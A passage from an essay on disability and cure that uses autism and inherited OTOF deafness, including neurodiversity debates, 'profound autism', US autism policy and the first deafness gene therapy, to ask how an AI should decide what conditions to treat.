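An AI would also have to hear from disabled people themselves. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three language models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral) to write social media posts as disabled people. They compared 360 posts from each model with posts by real disabled people on Reddit, and found that the models often idealised disabled lives and left out much of the difficulty. Other researchers they cite had models fill in questionnaires as disabled people and found the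 opposite bias, with answers skewed towards low incomes and low life satisfaction. Disabled people who post on Reddit may be unhappier than disabled people in general, and much stronger models now exist. But even a perfect imitation could only repeat what disabled people had already said, so it could not reveal that they had since changed their minds about a treatment that didn't exist when they wrote.

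Suppose an AI found that nine in ten people who had refused a treatment for fatigue wanted to continue it after trying it for a month. The AI could tell the next person who refused about this result and offer her the same trial. She might still be among the few who would not want to continue, or her reason for refusing might have nothing to do with how well off she would be.

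## Neurodiversity and the case of autism

Psychiatrists diagnose autism from difficulties with social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. The diagnosis covers people who hold demanding jobs as well as people who will never speak or live alone. Someone who tries a drug for fatigue can remain much the same person, only less tired. Many autistic people doubt that autism could be temporarily removed in the same way, because it constantly affects how they perceive, think and deal with others.

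### Where the idea came from

After the Second World War, psychiatric patients began to campaign for their rights, encouraged by the civil rights, feminist and gay rights movements (Dyck and Russell, 2020). Autistic people organised later, in the 1990s, and did much of it through email lists. In 1993 the autistic activist Jim Sinclair asked parents not to mourn for their autistic children, arguing that nobody could separate the autism from the person.

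Writers usually credit the word "neurodiversity" to Judy Singer, an Australian sociologist, and *A dual design thinking* traces it to her 1998 thesis. The journalist Harvey Blume published the idea in *The Atlantic* that September, and the philosopher Robert Chapman (2021) calls him the first to articulate it in writing. Some autistic scholars have since argued that members of the email lists had already developed it together. Singer and Blume both drew on ecology. Blume suggested that a variety of minds might matter as much to humanity as a variety of species does to life in general. Others soon applied the idea to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and Tourette's syndrome.

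### Three claims that people run together

Someone who defends neurodiversity may be claiming that autism is not a dysfunction, that it is not bad in itself, or that autistic people deserve acceptance and should not have to act normal. Many defenders believe all three. In *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?*, Hughes describes them as arguing that autism is not a disorder because it is not intrinsically harmful. This argument draws a conclusion about disorder from a claim about harm, but any of the three claims could be true without the others.

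If autism is not a dysfunction, an AI told to repair dysfunctions should leave it alone. It could still help a lonely autistic man, just as doctors help grieving people. If autism is a dysfunction but no worse for a person than a missing kidney, the AI has no reason to prevent it in children, though it could treat the harmful conditions that often come with it.

The claim about acceptance is a moral one, and no discovery about the brain could refute it. It is a reason not to train a boy to sit on his hands so that his classmates won't stare, and not to force a cure on anyone, but it is no reason to deny a cure to an adult who asks for one. The movement doesn't reject medicine in general either. According to *Developmental diversity*, the neurodiversity standpoint is compatible with clinical support and biological research. Pitney (2026) reports in *Defining Profound Autism* that Ari Ne'eman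 of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), a group run by autistic people, has said that "we don't think we need fixing" but that he is comfortable with the word "disability".

### Is autism a dysfunction?

On Wakefield's account, autistic people could contest the diagnosis by showing that no evolved mechanism has failed. In 2020 he, David Wasserman and Jordan Conrad examined several attempts to show this, which Bošnjak summarises in *Is autism a mental disorder?*

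One argument starts from the psychologist Uta Frith's theory that autistic people take in details better than the whole they belong to. An autistic reader might remember everything that happened in a story and miss its point. This can be an advantage, because some optical illusions depend on context and fool autistic people less. Wakefield and his co-authors reply that young children are also harder to fool, and become easier to fool as their perception matures. They add that missing the context can be dangerous, as it was for a young autistic man who jumped off a cruise ship because he wanted a swim. Some autistic people have extraordinary gifts for memory or drawing, but Wakefield and his co-authors think the harm of autism usually outweighs them, and point out that Crohn's disease also has a benefit, since it helps people lose weight.

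These arguments are better evidence of harm than of dysfunction. Resembling a child in one respect doesn't show that a mechanism has failed. Adults who digest milk easily have kept an ability that most mammals lose after infancy, and nobody thinks their development went wrong. The man on the ship was in danger whether his brain had malfunctioned or was built differently. Wakefield and his co-authors themselves think that autism in people who function well is probably not a disorder. Bošnjak would decide such cases one at a time, by how much harm each person suffers. That is a sensible way to decide who needs help, but measuring harm more carefully won't show whether a mechanism has failed.

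Chapman proposes an ecological account of function. Boorse and Wakefield ask what a part of the body or mind does for the individual who has it, whereas ecologists ask what an organism contributes to the survival of a larger system. On Chapman's model, a mental trait contributes to a function if it tends to help either an individual or a group to persist. Dysfunction is a clash, for instance between a person and the people around them, so it never lies in one person's mind alone. A trait can help at one level and hinder at another. Chapman's example is the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, who is autistic. Being poorly attuned to ordinary social life may be disabling for her, but she thinks it helped her campaign succeed.

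Chapman also suggests that a group with a range of minds may solve problems better than a uniform one. Some of the studies Chapman cites found that teams did better when their members thought differently from one another, though in one study very large differences made communication harder and lowered the group's intelligence. These studies are weak evidence about autism because they concern cognitive diversity in general, such as differences among company directors.

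A larger difficulty is that a trait can be good for a group and bad for the person who has it. One copy of the sickle-cell gene helps protect against malaria, for instance, but a child who inherits two copies can be in pain. An AI that judged function by benefit to the group might refuse to help an autistic engineer who wanted to change, because her colleagues benefited from the way she thought. Chapman rules out the worst form of this reasoning by insisting that people have the same value and rights however useful they are. Chapman also admits that the model doesn't draw a precise line between function and dysfunction, and doesn't suit conditions such as anencephaly, in which a baby is born without most of its brain.

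So the ecological model doesn't refute Wakefield, because "function" has a different meaning in each account. A man's difficulty in reading faces could be the failure of an evolved mechanism and also help his research team. But Chapman gives a good reason to be suspicious when scientists confidently report such failures. He quotes the autism researcher Laurent Mottron, who complained that scientists had described differences in autistic people's brains as deficits whether the cortex was thicker or thinner than expected. An AI that counted the papers reporting deficits would mistake the way scientists habitually describe autistic brains for evidence that something in them has failed.

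### One diagnosis, many kinds of biology

Both sides have tended to argue about autism as if it were one thing. In *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025) analysed 239 pieces of information, mostly from questionnaires, about each of 5,392 autistic children aged 4 to 18. They used a statistical model to group children with similar overall patterns of traits, and settled on four groups. They then compared the children's genes with those of non-autistic siblings.

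| Group | Share | Compared with other autistic children | Genetic findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social/behavioural | 37% | More social difficulty, anxiety and attention problems, but no early delays | Damaging mutations in genes most active after birth |
| Moderate challenges | 34% | Fewer difficulties of every kind | Mutations in genes that people can more often do without |
| Mixed, with developmental delay | 19% | Later to walk and talk, with less anxiety and ADHD | Both new and inherited rare mutations, often in genes active before birth |
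| Broadly affected | 10% | More difficulties of every kind | The most new damaging mutations |

The researchers found much the same groups among 861 children in a separate study, so the pattern is not specific to one sample. The number of groups is less certain. Four was not the clear best choice on every statistical measure, and the researchers chose it partly because clinicians found four groups easier to interpret than three or six. Three months later, Zhang, Grove and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis*, reported another division, between people diagnosed earlier and later in life.

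Other scientists have divided autistic people differently. *How many autism subtypes are there?* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) lists about nine claims to have found two, three, four or five subtypes, and criticizes journalists for rarely mentioning how little these claims agree. Some disagreement is to be expected, since sorting brain scans will not produce the same groups as sorting questionnaires. But until the groupings converge, an AI would be rash to treat any of them as a list of separate diseases.

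The genetic results still matter to the argument about dysfunction. People very rarely carry disabled copies of certain genes, because natural selection weeds out the mutations. Litman and colleagues found more new mutations of this kind in all four autistic groups than in the siblings, and most in the broadly affected group. A disabled copy of such a gene is about as close as biologists can get to the failure that Wakefield's definition requires. But these are averages, and they don't show that every child in a group carries such a mutation, so autism may involve a dysfunction in some children and not in others. Scientists have linked more than 100 rare mutations to autism, according to *Autism subtypes identified using cross-species functional connectivity analyses*, so an AI told to cure autism would not find one underlying problem shared by all autistic people.

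### The dispute over "profound autism"

In 2021 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for autistic people who need access to an adult day and night. Its supporters think that researchers and the public have lost sight of these people since psychiatrists merged several older diagnoses into one spectrum. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a speaker who showed an audience a video of an autistic man talking about turning his special interest into a job. People gasped at the speaker's other video, which showed a child self-injuring, although such scenes are part of a normal day for many families.

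In *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism*, Siegel, Lord and colleagues (2026) report that most behavioural and brain-imaging studies of autism have left out severely affected people, and that the share of treatment studies including them has fallen steeply in twenty years. To help researchers study this group, the team asked experts to agree on a definition of profound autism. To meet it, a person must be at least eight, function far below their age in daily life and need adult supervision to stay safe and well. They must also have an IQ below 50, or no speech beyond single words and set phrases, or both. In the final survey, 59 of 78 people (76%) agreed with the definition. Of the 70 respondents to the first survey, 30 were clinicians, 29 were researchers, 7 were relatives and only 2 identified themselves as autistic, so the agreement is largely among professionals.

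The number of autistic children counted as having profound autism depends heavily on the definition. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates that nearly 17% of autistic 8-year-olds have profound autism, down from 27% in its 2023 estimate, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026). The estimate fell partly because the new definition also requires poor daily functioning.

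Autistic-led groups have opposed the category. ASAN (2022) told a federal committee that it had continually opposed splitting autism into several diagnoses, and asked instead for research on which services work, including for people with the greatest support needs. In September 2026 it published a toolkit against the new label. ASAN (2026) compares the label to older "functioning labels" such as "low-functioning". In a passage from the toolkit that Pulrang (2026) quotes in *9/22/26*, ASAN objects to the ideas behind the label as well as the words.

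Their worry has some basis in medical practice. *Grave Concerns About “Profound Autism” and Diagnostic Overshadowing* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2023) describes an autistic person with ALS, a fatal disease that causes progressive muscle weakness. People around the person mistook the weakness for "challenging behaviour" caused by severe autism, and doctors diagnosed the ALS only a couple of months before the person died. In *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”*, Kapp (2023) adds that autistic people who speak very little can communicate, especially with a responsive partner, and that they need non-verbal tests to show what they can do.

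Siegel and colleagues recommend their definition only for research, where it could do good by getting neglected people into studies. It becomes dangerous when a nurse uses it to explain why a patient has stopped walking. An AI could record that a boy cannot speak and needs constant supervision, because his carers need to know this, and still investigate new weakness as urgently as it would in anyone else.

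### Who wants a cure

In *Whose Expertise Is It?*, autistic participants rated finding a cure for autism as much less important than non-autistic participants did (an average of −1.28 against 0.20, with higher scores meaning more important). Autistic participants also gave less importance to helping autistic people appear normal (−0.88 against −0.15). Family members did not differ from other respondents on either question, so the parents who campaign for a cure don't speak for all parents.

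About half of the autistic participants explained their answers about a cure. Of these, 87% gave reasons in line with neurodiversity, and one complained that money went to finding a cure instead of developing support. But 15% expressed some support for the medical model. One of them was glad for autistic people who were content, but wrote, "I personally struggle with it". Another participant didn't think autism was a disease, but would not deny a cure to others who might want one. The survey measured how important participants thought a cure was, not whether they would take one, so an AI that read low scores as refusals would misjudge some of them.

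Surveys also leave out many of the people whose treatment is most in dispute. *Priorities for change for autistic people across Europe* reports on 1,709 people in the European Union and Britain, just over half of them autistic. About 95% of respondents filled in the questionnaire without support, which hardly anyone who meets the definition of profound autism could have done. The National Council on Severe Autism argues that the language of disability rights often reflects the needs and values of the most verbal and independent autistic adults.

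Some parents go further. James Terminello, whom Pitney quotes, writes that anyone able to challenge autism research is not autistic on a scale he cares to recognise. That can't be right as a rule of evidence, because it would disqualify every autistic person who is able to discuss the research. But he is right that a man who writes essays about his own autism may know little about the life of a boy who bites his hands until they bleed. An AI trying to help the boy should listen to the essayist, who knows what it is like to find a noisy room unbearable, and to the boy's mother, who knows what happened before he last bit himself. Above all, it should learn from the boy, through whatever he can show of what he likes and dreads.

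### American policy since 2025

Politicians have talked of curing autism for years. In 2013 President Obama listed it with Alzheimer's as a disease that doctors could not yet cure. On 22 September 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went further and called autism an epidemic in *President Trump, Secretary Kennedy Announce Bold Actions to Tackle Autism Epidemic* (2025). Its *Autism Announcement Fact Sheet* put the prevalence of autism at 1 in 31 among American children born in 2014. It also announced a notice to doctors about the use of the painkiller acetaminophen, recipients of research grants, and a "promising treatment for symptoms of autism", the folate drug leucovorin. The Transmitter reported that the grants totaled $50 million for 13 projects on the causes of autism or therapies for it.

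Two days later, ASAN and four other disability organisations replied in a joint statement, which the Autism Society (2025) published. They accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of repeating debunked claims and of "continued disrespect for autistic people". Many autism scientists also objected to the announcement. In January 2026 Kennedy appointed 21 new members to the committee that coordinates federal autism policy. HHS described the purpose as better research, diagnosis, treatment and prevention (*Secretary Kennedy Appoints New Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee to Advance Fight Against Autism*, 2026).

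Better evidence could settle part of this dispute, such as whether a painkiller taken in pregnancy affects a child's brain. But officials who see autism as an epidemic will look for causes and ways to prevent new cases, while ASAN has asked for years for research on services that help autistic people live well. An AI that took its research targets from the government of the day would also adopt that government's view of whether autism is something to prevent.

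The leucovorin announcement also shows what can happen when people treat autism as a single target. The drug regulator's press release was narrower than the fact sheet and concerned people with cerebral folate deficiency, a shortage of folate in the brain, who also had developmental delays with autistic traits. Treating a child's folate deficiency is ordinary medicine, and doctors can do it without taking any view on autism.

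### Treating one part at a time

The same approach might work for much else that people call autism. Imagine Nadia, who is nineteen, autistic and epileptic. The noise of hand dryers hurts her. She doesn't speak, but she can type short answers on a tablet. She knows every bus route in her city and can't stand small talk. She asks an AI for help, and her parents ask it to make her "less autistic".

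The AI should offer to treat Nadia's epilepsy. Seizures can injure or kill her, and nobody in the debate wants to preserve them. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who is sympathetic to neurodiversity, calls epilepsy a sign of brain dysfunction and says that it often accompanies autism but "is not autism itself". Nadia may still care which drug she takes, because one that stops her seizures might leave her too drowsy to enjoy anything.

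If hand dryers cause an autistic student real pain, her sensitivity to sound is bad for her even if her hearing works perfectly. The cheapest remedy is to put paper towels in the toilets at her college, and ear defenders would help her elsewhere. If she still dreads going out, she might want a drug that makes sounds less painful. She should be able to stop taking it if it also makes music dull.

Nadia's lack of speech deserves attention early, because the AI needs her answers to decide about everything else. She could have speech lessons if she wants them, but she shouldn't have to wait for speech before getting a better way to type. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites trials in which language models reduced the effort of typing. But a language model can also write things she didn't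 mean. In facilitated communication, helpers supported the hands of people who didn't speak while they typed, and controlled tests in the 1990s showed that the helpers were writing the messages, usually without knowing it. An AI that finishes Nadia's sentences could do the same, so it should check its guesses with her, especially when they agree with her parents.

Her interest in bus routes gives her pleasure and might lead to a job. The AI should leave that interest alone unless she forgets to eat or sleep, and then it should help her with those.

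Nadia's dislike of small talk harms nobody, but it may keep her from getting a job if her interviewer expects chat about the weather. The AI could suggest that the employer skip the small talk and test her knowledge of buses. It could also teach her a few stock phrases, if she would find them useful. It shouldn't assume that the awkwardness is all her fault. Language models may tend to make this assumption; Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini portrayed autistic people as socially dependent.

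Ne'eman explains in *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote "Passing"* why her parents' request is a bad target. Some researchers and clinicians measure success by how many diagnostic traits disappear, which makes looking typical the goal. Ne'eman would separate traits that are harmful or distressing in themselves, such as self-injury, from traits that other people merely look down on. Suppose an AI had to lower a patient's score on a checklist of 30 autistic traits, each worth one point. Suppressing six harmless habits would lower the score six times as much as getting him to stop banging his head against a wall.

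### Whether the parts come apart

Sinclair thought that taking away someone's autism would leave a different person. Terminello writes of parents who "still mourn the loss of the child that could have been". They disagree about almost everything else, but both picture the child without autism as a different person. If they are right, going through Nadia's traits one by one could miss what matters most.

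In practice, the same attention to detail may make the hand dryer unbearable to Nadia and the bus map delightful, so that no drug could change one without the other. The AI can't settle this by definition, but she could find out by trying a treatment that wears off. She might decide that her delight in the map is worth the pain.

Autism is harder to separate from another condition when both have the same cause. Litman and colleagues found that, in the group with developmental delays, damaging mutations were concentrated in genes for the sodium channels that let nerve cells fire. Faults in these channels can also cause epilepsy. Baron-Cohen can separate the seizures from the autism when a doctor treats the seizures with a drug. But if an AI repaired the gene in a baby, it might prevent the seizures and also change how the child thought, spoke and felt about other people, so it would have to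 consider all these effects together.

Autism may also have no core for a cure to remove. Wakefield and his co-authors, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, see it as a network of related cases with no shared essence. That makes it easier to believe that Nadia could lose her seizures, or even her dislike of small talk, and still be herself. People become parents, learn languages and lose their faith without becoming someone else. But if enough of her traits changed, she would eventually stop being autistic, even though no single treatment had cured her.

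If she had chosen every step and could have stopped at any point, it is hard to see what would be wrong with that. Linnell argues in *This Machine Kills Ableism* that anyone who wants to become neurotypical should be free to do so, and that non-autistic people should be equally free to become autistic. Linnell also warns defenders of neurodiversity not to rely on autism being incurable. An AI might find a cure within a few years, and autistic people who wanted to stay as they were would still be entitled to refuse it.

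A baby with one of these mutations hasn't yet developed interests that treatment could take away, or views about how she likes to socialise. The AI could estimate her chances of having seizures and of learning to speak, but it couldn't let her try a treatment for a month or ask whether she would rather grow up with or without it.

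## Deafness as a medical condition and as a culture

Researchers have found no single fault that all autistic people share, so people can still disagree about whether autism is a dysfunction. There is much less room for that disagreement with one inherited form of deafness, because biologists know which gene is broken, which protein is missing and which step in hearing fails as a result. In April 2026, American regulators approved a treatment that supplies a working copy of the gene. Yet many Deaf people (the capital letter marks members of a signing cultural community, whether or not they have this form of deafness) describe themselves as a linguistic minority with nothing to cure. An AI therefore can't decide what to fix from the biology alone.

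### One missing protein

When sound reaches the inner ear, it bends tiny hairs on the inner hair cells of the cochlea, the organ that turns vibration into nerve signals. Calcium then flows into the cells, and small packets inside them fuse with the cell surface and release a chemical messenger onto the nerve that leads to the brain. *Sound effects* (Schott, Morgan and Schambach, 2026) describes a protein called otoferlin as the main calcium sensor controlling this release.

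A child who inherits two faulty copies of the otoferlin gene, OTOF, has hair cells in the ear that respond to sound but can't pass the signal on. Selvasingh and Shinn (2026) write in *Restoration, Not Bypass* that "The ear is not absent; the signal is." The child's parents can usually hear, because one working copy is enough.

### A language and a history

There are many signed languages, each with its own grammar and vocabulary. Deaf people also have their own schools, clubs and sporting competitions. *Defending Deaf Culture* (Sparrow, 2005) argues that this combination makes Deaf people more like an ethnic group than like most subcultures. The British Deaf Association, a membership organisation run by Deaf people, puts the signing community in the United Kingdom at about 90,000. Parliament recognised British Sign Language in law in 2022.

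For much of the history of deaf education, hearing experts tried to get rid of signing. In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan resolved that schools should teach deaf children through speech. The British Deaf Association says this drove sign language out of schools, and that teachers punished generations of deaf children, sometimes physically, for using it. Alexander Graham Bell, who was married to a deaf woman, disapproved of signing and backed a campaign to discourage deaf people from marrying one another. The historian Brian Greenwald described that campaign in 2024 at a panel held by Gallaudet University, an American university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. He added that Finland, Germany and Japan sterilised deaf people, and that in the 1920s even the American National Association of the Deaf encouraged its own community not to marry.

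None of this shows that gene therapy is wrong. But the educators at Milan thought they were helping, and an AI that had learned about deafness from their writings would have agreed.

Some Deaf people speak of "Deaf gain" instead of hearing loss. In *I’m a deaf mom raising a deaf child*, the novelist Nović (2024) credits her deafness with making her a better problem solver and a more creative writer. Sparrow mentions a sharper awareness of gesture and movement, and points out that deafness can be an advantage in very noisy places. Some of these gains come from signing, which hearing people can learn, and others may come from deafness itself. These gains are compatible with a fault in the ear, but an AI that listed only what deaf people can't do would overestimate the harm.

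### The case against developing a cure

In 1997 Harlan Lane and Michael Grodin asked whether it would be ethical to give deaf children cochlear implants, electronic devices that stimulate the hearing nerve, even if the devices worked almost perfectly. Sparrow cites them for the claim that Deaf culture is a deaf child's birthright. His own argument is about research, and goes roughly as follows:

1. People who share a language, a history and their own institutions have a culture, and Deaf people share all three.
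2. Deaf culture depends on deaf children from hearing families joining it, because about 90% of deaf children have hearing parents.
3. If a treatment works well, nearly all hearing parents will choose it.
4. So a treatment that works well will probably destroy Deaf culture in the long run.
5. A government should not take sides between its citizens' cultures, least of all by helping to destroy one.
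6. So a government should not pay for research into such a treatment.

Sparrow accepts that other considerations might outweigh this argument, and he does not apply it to treatments for people who lose their hearing after learning to speak.

In a later paper, *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow asks readers to imagine a persecuted linguistic minority whose children do badly at school and struggle to find work. The government gives every child a "Babel fish", the creature in Douglas Adams's novels that sits in the ear and translates any language. The children do better, but within two generations the minority culture has shrunk greatly and is likely to disappear eventually. Most of us would feel that something had gone wrong, even if no child was worse off. We might also ask why the government had altered the children instead of the schools.

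One objection is that these children already belonged to the minority, whereas most deaf babies are born into hearing families. Davis (1997), in *Cochlear Implants and the Claims of Culture*, denies that a physical characteristic can make someone a member of a culture. That seems right about newborns, since a deaf baby in a hearing family knows no more sign language than her hearing brother did at that age. Sparrow concedes much of this. He thinks that once a perfect treatment exists, hearing parents may use it and Deaf parents may decline it, so his objection is to paying for its development.

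Levy (2007), in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?*, replies that if parents have a strong claim to share their culture with their children, we need a very good reason to deny them the means to do so. He thinks the loss of Deaf culture would be sad but not tragic, because the children who might have joined it would have more choices elsewhere. Levy also writes that only 10% of deafness is inherited, which is probably a slip. About half of hearing loss at birth is genetic, but hearing parents often carry the genes without knowing it. His argument depends only on the fact that most deaf children have hearing parents, which nobody disputes.

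A culture can also be worth keeping without the condition that sustains it. Hearing people can learn to sign, as the hearing children of Deaf adults often do growing up, and governments could teach sign language in every school. This is a good answer to anyone who would keep children deaf to preserve a language, but it may not save the language. On the American island of Martha's Vineyard, where inherited deafness was once common, hearing islanders signed too, but their sign language died out after deaf births became rare. Sparrow notes that Deaf people disagree about whether hearing signers fully belong.

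Levy also objects that deafness, unlike membership of a minority, is a failure of the body. Sparrow answers that we wouldn't alter a child's body to protect her from racism, so we still need to explain why a bodily cause makes alteration acceptable. If the explanation is that deafness makes lives worse, Deaf people who live well are evidence against it. This reply works against anyone who assumes that dysfunction alone justifies treatment, which Boorse would also deny. It works less well against a parent who wants her daughter to hear music. The Babel fish gives a child access to other people, but hearing also gives her sounds she could enjoy alone, which no change in society could provide.

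Some deaf people want to hear. Adults have volunteered for gene therapy trials. Nović would not choose treatment for her son while he is a child, but she would support him if he chose it as an adult. A ban on research would override the wishes of deaf people who want to hear for the sake of a community that some of them never joined.

Sparrow's distinction between developing a treatment and using it still matters to an AI that picks research targets. By his argument, hearing parents have a stronger claim to use an existing treatment without interference than to have expensive public research done to develop one. But this difference depends on the research being expensive. If an AI could design a therapy within a week of a family asking for one, refusing would begin to look more like interfering with the family than like declining to fund a programme.

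### Cochlear implants and children without a language

More than a million people have received cochlear implants since the 1980s. The device bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the auditory nerve through electrodes. According to *Treating Hearing Loss*, a review of the technology, users generally understand speech well in quiet places but have trouble with pitch and with noisy rooms, and results are unsatisfactory in nearly 20% of patients. Implants work particularly well when the hair cells survive but their signal doesn't reach the nerve, as with OTOF deafness. *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits of early implants, combined with rehabilitation, as well established. Hearing parents of a baby with OTOF deafness therefore had implants as an alternative to gene therapy.

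The worst outcome is a child who has no full language. Sparrow feared that implants would leave some children between two cultures, unable to follow speech reliably and never taught to sign. This can happen when parents avoid signing because they think it will discourage speech. The British Deaf Association reports that medical professionals still advise parents against signing for this reason, and calls the advice "quite simply wrong". It adds that the implant starts to work a considerable time after the operation, and that this gap often falls at an age when children urgently need language.

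Nović describes Aissam Dam, a deaf boy who grew up in Morocco without schooling and communicated in signs he had invented. He began learning Spanish Sign Language only about three years before he received gene therapy in Philadelphia at age 11. His hearing test afterwards was nearly normal, but Nović writes that he could not understand speech and probably never would. She puts the critical period for learning a first language at roughly the first five years of life, and says that missing it can cause permanent cognitive damage.

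Much of the public case about language deprivation comes from Deaf organisations, which have an interest in more children signing. But people who support treatment make the same basic point. The FDA, the American drug regulator, warns that late diagnosis of hearing loss can cause lasting delays in speech and language. The World Federation of the Deaf's *WFD Position Paper on the Right to Sign Language* also cites the World Health Organization's recognition that deaf infants benefit from early access to signing.

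People disagree about what causes the harms associated with deafness. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that babies with the OTOF mutation are completely deaf at birth, and that this affects speech and "can hinder cognitive development". But a deaf baby whose parents sign has a language from the start. Levy argues that deafness narrows a child's future, and points out that Deaf people do badly on several social and economic measures. Some of this disadvantage may come from years without language and some from prejudice. An AI that compared the records of deaf and hearing adults could easily attribute all of it to the inability to hear.

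An AI advising hearing parents should therefore suggest that they start signing as soon as they learn their baby is deaf, whatever they decide about treatment. Sparrow doubted that families would keep up both languages, because signing well makes the hard work of learning to use an implant less rewarding, but he said this was an empirical question and that he might be wrong. Even if he is right, a child who speaks a little less fluently but can always communicate is much better off than one who spends three years waiting for a treatment to work.

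### The first gene therapy for deafness

Otarmeni, made by the American company Regeneron, gives inner hair cells a working OTOF gene. Harmless viruses carry the gene into the cells, but it is too long to fit in one virus, so the company splits it between two. The halves join once they are in the same cell. A genetic switch restricts production of the gene's protein to hair cells. A surgeon infuses the treatment into the cochlea, one dose per ear.

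The FDA approved the gene therapy Otarmeni on 23 April 2026, 61 days after Regeneron filed its application, based on a single trial of 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years, with no comparison group. Hearing improved in 16 of the 20 children whose results the regulator could evaluate. All had started with severe-to-profound or profound deafness, meaning they heard nothing quieter than about 90 decibels at some or all pitches. McNulty (2026) reports in *Lunsotogene Parvec Becomes First FDA-Approved Gene Therapy for OTOF-Related Hearing Loss* that, to count as a success, a child had to detect sounds at an average of 70 decibels or quieter after 24 weeks. Normal hearing begins at 25 decibels or below, so a child could succeed in the trial and still need a hearing aid to follow a conversation. With longer follow-up, 42% reached normal hearing and could detect whispers.

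The lack of a comparison group matters little for the main result, because children with this condition don't start hearing on their own, but it makes the therapy's effect on their lives much harder to judge. To find out whether it helps them learn language, researchers would have to compare them with children who received implants early, and ideally with deaf children who sign from birth. Kim and colleagues say that the therapy's long-term effects on speech and language are not fully understood. Parents are therefore choosing before most of the outcomes they care about have been measured. The FDA granted accelerated approval, and may make its continuation depend on whether the hearing lasts and whether speech and quality of life improve.

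A larger Chinese trial followed 42 people for up to two and a half years, and 90% of them recovered some hearing. Two of the three adults in the trial responded well, though adults gained less than children, according to Live Science's *Gene therapy improves hearing in 90% of patients with inherited deafness*. Schott and colleagues think treatment can work in adults because the ear stays intact in this form of deafness. A deaf girl could in principle wait and choose for herself at 18. But if she had grown up only signing, her brain might by then be poor at making sense of speech, so waiting could also limit her options.

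About 50 babies a year are born with OTOF deafness in the United States, where Regeneron is providing the drug free. In August 2026, a children's hospital in Milwaukee became the first American centre to give the approved drug, treating two children, according to WVBO-FM's *Children’s Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026).

Faults in another gene, GJB2, are far more common, accounting for about half of recessive hearing loss without other symptoms. OTOF accounts for 2% to 8% of inherited cases of that kind. The French company Sensorion gave up its own OTOF therapy in June 2026, citing competition from Regeneron, and turned to GJB2, according to Jensen's *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy* (2026). French regulators authorised its GJB2 trial on 31 August, and the company hopes to treat the first patient by early 2027,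 according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026). The trial will test safety in one ear before moving on to both. GJB2 deafness will be harder to treat than OTOF deafness, because cells in the ear degenerate when GJB2 is faulty, and a working gene can't help cells that have died. A powerful AI might quickly remove obstacles of this kind.

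### How deaf organisations responded

Two weeks after the approval, the National Association of the Deaf accepted in *Standing Our Ground* (2026) that gene therapy could treat serious and life-threatening conditions, but "firmly" opposed using it to alter hearing status. The association regards being Deaf as a form of human diversity and attributes the difficulties Deaf people face to barriers in society. It wants Deaf people involved at every stage of genetic research, and money spent on education, access and jobs instead of on removing a linguistic minority.

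In 1993 the association strongly criticised cochlear implants for young children, but in 2000 it dropped those criticisms and emphasised informed choice by parents. Sparrow thinks Deaf institutions had little alternative, because so many parents were choosing implants that the institutions could have become irrelevant to deaf children if they had kept opposing the devices. The change is therefore weak evidence that Deaf people had been persuaded.

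A group of scholars and administrators at Gallaudet University responded the day after the approval. They affirmed "without reservation" the value that deaf people bring to the world, but also recognised that some deaf people and families might see the therapy as a meaningful option. They wrote that others would feel grief or resistance, and that all these responses were legitimate. They insisted that people be fully informed and free to decide without coercion. The main practical difference from the national association's position is that the association opposes a family's choice to use the treatment.

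British organisations took positions in 2024, after reports that gene therapy had given hearing to a toddler, Opal Sandy. The British Deaf Association rejected the medical model and demanded a full discussion, with Deaf people at its centre, before doctors used such treatments widely. But it said that deaf children have a right to both signed and spoken language. In *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024), the National Deaf Children's Society supports families whichever way they choose and promises to help them get treatment where it is clinically appropriate. It doesn't regard deafness as an illness either, and it opposes genetic screening of the whole adult population because it fears a society that no longer tolerates deafness.

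AG Bell, an American association that promotes listening and spoken language, welcomed the early trial results in 2024. In *The Buzz Around Gene Therapy*, Bertrand quotes one of the association's officers describing "the edge of a new frontier".

An AI that asked one of these organisations what deaf people want would get a clear answer that many deaf people reject. In its statement, the national association in America uses "Deaf" to include everyone who is hard of hearing, even people who have never signed. None of the organisations can speak for a baby who has not yet learned any language.

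### What the theories say about OTOF deafness

Two hypothetical baby girls, Ada and Beth, have the same OTOF mutation. Ada's parents are Deaf and sign to her from birth. Beth's parents can hear, have never met a Deaf person and don't yet know any signs.

| Account | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Biostatistical | Both have a disease | How well their hair cells work compared with those of other girls their age |
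| Harmful dysfunction | Beth has a disorder; Ada may not | Whether their culture considers deafness harmful |
| Welfarist | Beth probably has a disability; Ada may have a milder one or none | How much deafness lowers their well-being, apart from prejudice |
| Mere-difference | Deafness by itself makes neither girl worse off | What their deafness is combined with |

On Boorse's theory, the parents' language is irrelevant, because inner hair cells typically pass on the signal. Kingma could still ask why deaf girls don't have a reference class of their own. The answer would affect whether to call the missing protein's absence a disease, but not what anyone knows about the protein.

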